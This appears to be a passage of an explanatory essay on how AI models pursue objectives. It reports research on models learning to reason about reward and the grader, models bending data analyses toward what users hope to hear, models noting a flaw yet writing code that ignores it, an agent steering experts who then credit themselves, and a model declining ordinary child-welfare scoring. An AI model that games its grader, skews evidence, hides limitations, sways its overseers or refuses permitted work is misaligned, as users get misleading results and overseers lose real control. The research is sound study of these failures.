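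*Physics of RL*, an online essay, models this idea mathematically. Each of an AI model's responses either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. The AI model can get better at both kinds, and improvement in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. In the simulations, reward-seeking came to dominate even when it was very rare at the start, as long as there were enough environments. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

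The result requires that reasoning about reward gives an average advantage at the start and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not improve performance when the model reasons about reward, an assumption it describes as "probably pretty unrealistic". One reader pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments too, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied training should favour every widely useful skill, including the ones developers want, so the practical question is how much of the benefit goes to reasoning about the grader.

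Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework. It treats a change in how often a trait appears as the combined effect of separate, measurable training pressures, and the team checked it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

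The o3 study followed one run over time and didn't compare runs with more and fewer environments, so it doesn't test that prediction. *Physics of RL* proposes a direct test on small language models. Researchers would first give the models some tendency to reason about reward and measure how much that reasoning helps in each environment. They would then train copies on different numbers of environments and see whether a weaker initial tendency is enough for reward-seeking to take over when there are more environments.

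## Whether a more capable model can work out the right objective

The boat-racing agent went round in circles because its score was the only information it had about the purpose of a race. A current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about races and could readily distinguish circling from winning. Some people therefore hope that exact objectives matter less now, because capable models will infer what people mean.

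### Instructions and incomplete contracts

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller hates but had not told the agent to avoid.

The optimistic answer is that a good enough model would avoid this mistake. Its training data includes many complaints about layovers, so it would pick a slightly more expensive flight or ask. An instruction in plain English doesn't have to include everything that matters, as a formula does, because a competent reader can infer the rest. Employers already rely on this when they leave obvious rules out of job descriptions. If this is right, greater capability helps with misspecified objectives instead of making them more dangerous.

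Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, gave a different answer in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Economists have long accepted that no contract covers every situation, because the parties can't foresee everything, each extra term costs money to write, and courts can't verify some of the things people care about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and there is a vase in its path. The reward doesn't cover vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't cover it, because custom, law and the prospect of an angry employer fill the gap.

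The two answers overlap, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also want AI systems that can interpret social norms as the worker does. They differ on what happens when a system misinterprets a norm, or when people haven't agreed on one. In either case, somebody needs the authority to correct the system.

A small calculation shows what correction is worth. An agent is considering an action that its instructions don't cover. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to its user and a 30 per cent chance that it does 20 worth of harm. Acting has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, so an agent that trusts its own estimate goes ahead. If it asks first, and the user knows which case it is, the user will allow only the good one, and the expected value is 7. With U for the action's value to the user and 0 for doing nothing,

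E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Asking is therefore never worse than acting alone, provided that it takes no time or effort and the user judges correctly. Hadfield-Menell and others based an earlier argument about off switches on this idea. But the same calculation can also support the optimists. If the model is 99 per cent sure, and that confidence is justified, acting is worth 9.7 and asking 9.9, so a user might reasonably prefer not to be asked.

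The answer depends on what "working out the objective" includes. It could mean only knowing the right target, or also acting on that knowledge without being told to. It could also include deciding whose goal counts, but knowing what each person wants doesn't give a model the right to choose between their goals.

### Why people leave things out

Ellis and Huang tested how well people can tell an AI agent what they want. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 per cent of a person's later decisions when given only their choices, and 71 per cent when given only their instructions. Two choices were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions.

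The problem was mostly in how people wrote the instructions. When an AI model wrote them after facing the same task, they worked about as well as the choices did. People also couldn't tell which method suited them, and picked the better agent about as often as they would have by chance.

The three-point gap is small, and it was measured on further choices, which favours an agent that has already seen choices. On Twitter, learning from behaviour produced angrier feeds than asking people what they wanted to see. A considered choice between lotteries is probably better evidence of what someone wants than a reflexive click. In either case the model has to guess something the person didn't say, so it matters how well models guess on a serious task.

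### Eleven models and a risk score

Zhang and Coston tested this in August and September 2026. They asked eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, health care and employment. In each setting, past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes, as counselling did in the school district. The right target was therefore the outcome a person would have without the intervention.

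Every request described the task, explained the columns and showed ten rows of data. The researchers added one of seven levels of guidance, ranging from none to a full statement of the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure. Each model answered 30 times at each level on four datasets, two of them for child welfare, for a total of 9,240 responses.

Another language model judged whether the code used an acceptable method, such as training only on people who hadn't received the intervention. For the newer models' code, its verdicts matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 cases in the main check. Nobody ran the code, so the study measures the choice of target, not the quality of the predictions.

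The results for the five newest models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were:

| Setting | Explained the problem, no guidance | Fixed it in code, no guidance | Fixed it in code, plain description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 80% | 23% | 100% |
| Health care | 42% | 2% | 99% |
| Employment | 81% | 78% | 99% |

The six older models did worse. Without guidance, they never chose the right target in child welfare or health care, and they chose it in 20 per cent of employment responses.

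The newer models also differed considerably from one another. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded without guidance in 24 of 30 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, and the other three models in 3 of 90 combined. Both Claude models were right every time on employment. Zhang and Coston suspect that familiarity helped, because the employment records come from a job-training study that specialists in causal inference have analysed for decades. A model trained on their papers may be recalling how to handle such data, which is less impressive than working it out but often just as useful.

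This mistake also matters more in some settings than in others. Only about 0.9 per cent of the patients in the health care data were in the programme. Even if enrolment saved $5,000 per patient, ignoring that saving would shift the average prediction by only $45, though by more for the kinds of patients hospitals enrol most often. In child welfare, workers investigate about half of all calls. In the real Allegheny County records, the estimated chance of a repeat call is 30 per cent without an investigation and 20 per cent with one. A model trained on all the records would predict about 25 per cent on average. It would underestimate the risk of not investigating, especially for the families whom investigations help most.

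### What the plain description told the models

The newer models chose the right target in 448 of 450 responses when given a plain description of the setting, without a formula or the name of a statistical method. The older models did so only 51 to 57 per cent of the time with the same description. This improvement is the best evidence here that a more capable model can work out the right objective.

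But the description contained a large hint. For child welfare, it said that outcomes might differ between investigated and uninvestigated cases because screening "may have protective effects", and that the finished model wouldn't know the screening decision because workers would make it after seeing the score. An analyst who can write that has already noticed the problem. The analysts most at risk haven't noticed it, so their requests would look more like the version without guidance.

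That version contained the necessary facts: investigated families had received counselling, home visits and other services, and the predictions would inform future screening. A careful statistician could have connected them, and the newer models usually did, at least in their explanations.

### Naming the problem without fixing it

In 86 of the 150 child-welfare responses without guidance, the newer models explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes but wrote code that ignored this. The same happened in 60 health care responses and 21 employment responses. One employment response trained a model on everybody's earnings and included this description of it: "It does not estimate earnings without training".

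There is a reasonable case for these responses. The child-welfare request was to build a model for repeat calls, and a response that does so while pointing out the limitation follows the instructions and is honest about the result. Of the 86 responses, 63 included an explicit warning that the code didn't estimate the risk if there were no investigation, which the user could read before asking for something else.

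The other 23 gave no such warning, and neither did 35 of the 60 in health care. Even a clear warning may have little effect, because the code goes into the agency's system while the explanation stays in a chat window. CarCorp's team could easily have explained that a credit score isn't the same as a good lead, but they kept predicting credit scores.

The newer models rarely claimed to have solved a problem that they hadn't. Without guidance, 5 of their 450 responses made a misleading claim about the target. They were less reliable at stating the assumptions behind their methods. When the request specified training only on people without the intervention, all of the models did so, but only 21 per cent of responses named any assumption that this requires, such as the absence of hidden confounding.

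The study also doesn't test the choice of proxy. In health care, Zhang and Coston counted a response as correct if it predicted what a patient would cost without the programme. A model could therefore get full marks and still reproduce the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because it would be using cost as a proxy for illness. Zhang and Coston acknowledge this and suggest testing proxies separately. That test would need unfamiliar cases, because any recent model has probably been trained on text about the hospital algorithm and could reject cost as a proxy from memory.

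### Teaching models the reasons

If models often detect a problem but don't act on it, developers could try to train them to act. They could reward the right behaviour in many examples, but examples, like contracts, can't cover every case. They could also teach the model the reasons behind the behaviour, hoping it will apply them to cases nobody listed.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate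 audits.

That last comparison is the most useful part for anyone setting objectives, because a developer who looked only at the test would have thought both methods worked. Telling them apart required a second measure, as it did with the hospital's cost scores.

It is less clear how far the effects of such training extend. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier result came from particular experiments on older models, so the two are compatible, but it is risky to assume that a principle learned in one setting will govern another. None of these experiments tested whether a model that had learned good principles would choose a better prediction target. A reward-seeking model might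 also recite the principles because it expects a grader to like them.

### When the user wants a particular answer

A model that is good at understanding people will also detect what they hope to hear. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested how this affects data analysis. They invented price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger, so they knew the merger's true effect. They then gave the data to fourteen models, with and without hints about the result the user wanted. The models most likely to find the right answer without a hint were often among the most likely to abandon it when given one.

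This is a problem for the optimistic answer. Inferring what people want but haven't said is the skill that would save the traveller from the long layover, and here it led models away from the evidence. Allen and Peterson suggest that this failure may be connected to capability, because a more capable analyst sees more defensible ways to run an analysis and so has more ways to reach a welcome result.

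*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) shows how much AI analysts' results can vary even when the target is already settled. The analysts were given a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. One hypothesis was that people who watch more television news have policy views that match their declared ideology more closely. The researchers ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, and a separate AI auditor rejected a third of them as unsound. Even among the analyses that passed, estimates for the television hypothesis ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as which other variables to include and how to combine election years.

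The instructions also changed the conclusions. Some analysts were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were encouraged to search through specifications until one supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, even after the audit. Only describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference.

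Other evidence is more reassuring. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared AI agents with human researchers who had studied immigration. The human researchers' estimates leaned towards their own attitudes. When two AI agents received an anti-immigration belief in their instructions, their average estimates hardly changed. The agents changed some of their methods, but not in a consistent direction.

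These findings are consistent with each other if models respond more to what a user wants than to what the user believes. The studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, an organization that asks for evidence that its programme works will get a less reliable answer than one that asks whether its programme works, and switching to a stronger model may not help.

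### Experts who adopt the agent's choice

The contracts answer relies on people to correct a model's mistakes. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) observes that organizations usually assume they will, because the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret the results. The paper behind that article tested this assumption.

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who do causal analysis for a living. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, an AI programming agent, to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend either extending the programme to every farm or closing it.

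*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices that participants had to make, on which competent analysts could differ. Participants had to choose whether to measure output by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which method of comparison to use, whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled, and whether to give large farms more weight. For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option but was instructed to switch if the data clearly supported the other one. Participants did not know about the coin tosses.

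Participants went with the agent's option in 86 per cent of the choices. On what to measure, which is the closest of the four to choosing a target variable, the figure was 92 per cent, Zhang and Coston note. If the participants had ignored the agent, they would have matched it half the time. Let q be the share of choices that the agent settled, and suppose the rest matched by chance. Then

q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.86

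and q is 0.72. This matches the paper's own estimate that the agent's preference shifted choices by 72 percentage points.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that participants who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. In 77 per cent of the choices, however, the agent gave its view before participants had taken a side. Afterwards, 77 per cent of participants repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

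The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference there moved the answer by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the coin tosses on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 per cent of recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The analysis was exploratory, but the result resembles the way CarCorp's target drifted.

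Both options were defensible every time, so the trial doesn't show that the experts made mistakes. With an hour to work, it can be sensible to go along with a colleague who has a decent argument. The participants were also new to farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. Seventeen had started before the researchers registered their plan. The agent also helped in other ways. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it.

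Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on correction. In the earlier calculation, asking the user raised the value of an action from 1 to 7 because the user knew better than the agent. If users simply approve the agent's suggestion 72 per cent of the time and judge properly the other 28 per cent, asking raises the value only to about 2.7 (0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 7). People might well be more careful when one option is harmful, but the trial didn't test this.

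Ordinary agents have preferences too. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no side to argue for, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If a hundred agencies used the same agent instead of each hiring an analyst, they could all end up with one measure of success, where their analysts might have chosen many. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents make the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. An analyst can also write down a preferred target before opening the tool.

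### Whose goal counts

Even if models always identified the right target and acted on it, and experts checked their work properly, the hospital would still have had to choose between targets. In Obermeyer and colleagues' figures, a model aimed at avoidable costs served the payer best, while a model aimed at chronic illness reached more of the sickest patients. A very capable assistant could explain this trade-off better than most consultants, but if the payer makes the request, it will still build the model that serves the payer.

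The comparison with contracts is strongest here, but both parties to a contract have agreed to it, and either can go to court. The patients a hospital scores haven't agreed to anything and usually don't know the score exists. Filling the gaps in the payer's instructions, however intelligently, doesn't help them unless a law, a regulator or the hospital itself gives their interests some weight. Those institutions can be slow, as New York's investigation of the cost algorithm suggests.

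A developer can also build some of that weight into the model, and Zhang and Coston came across an example by accident. In 43 child-welfare responses, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol declined to score individual children, citing concerns about ranking families, and offered overall statistics on screening decisions instead. Wang and colleagues, who object to predictive optimization, might have approved, though a county with too few caseworkers might have found the refusal presumptuous. The five newer models never declined. A county that upgraded from GPT-5.6 Sol to one of them would have lost these occasional refusals without anyone there deciding to remove them.
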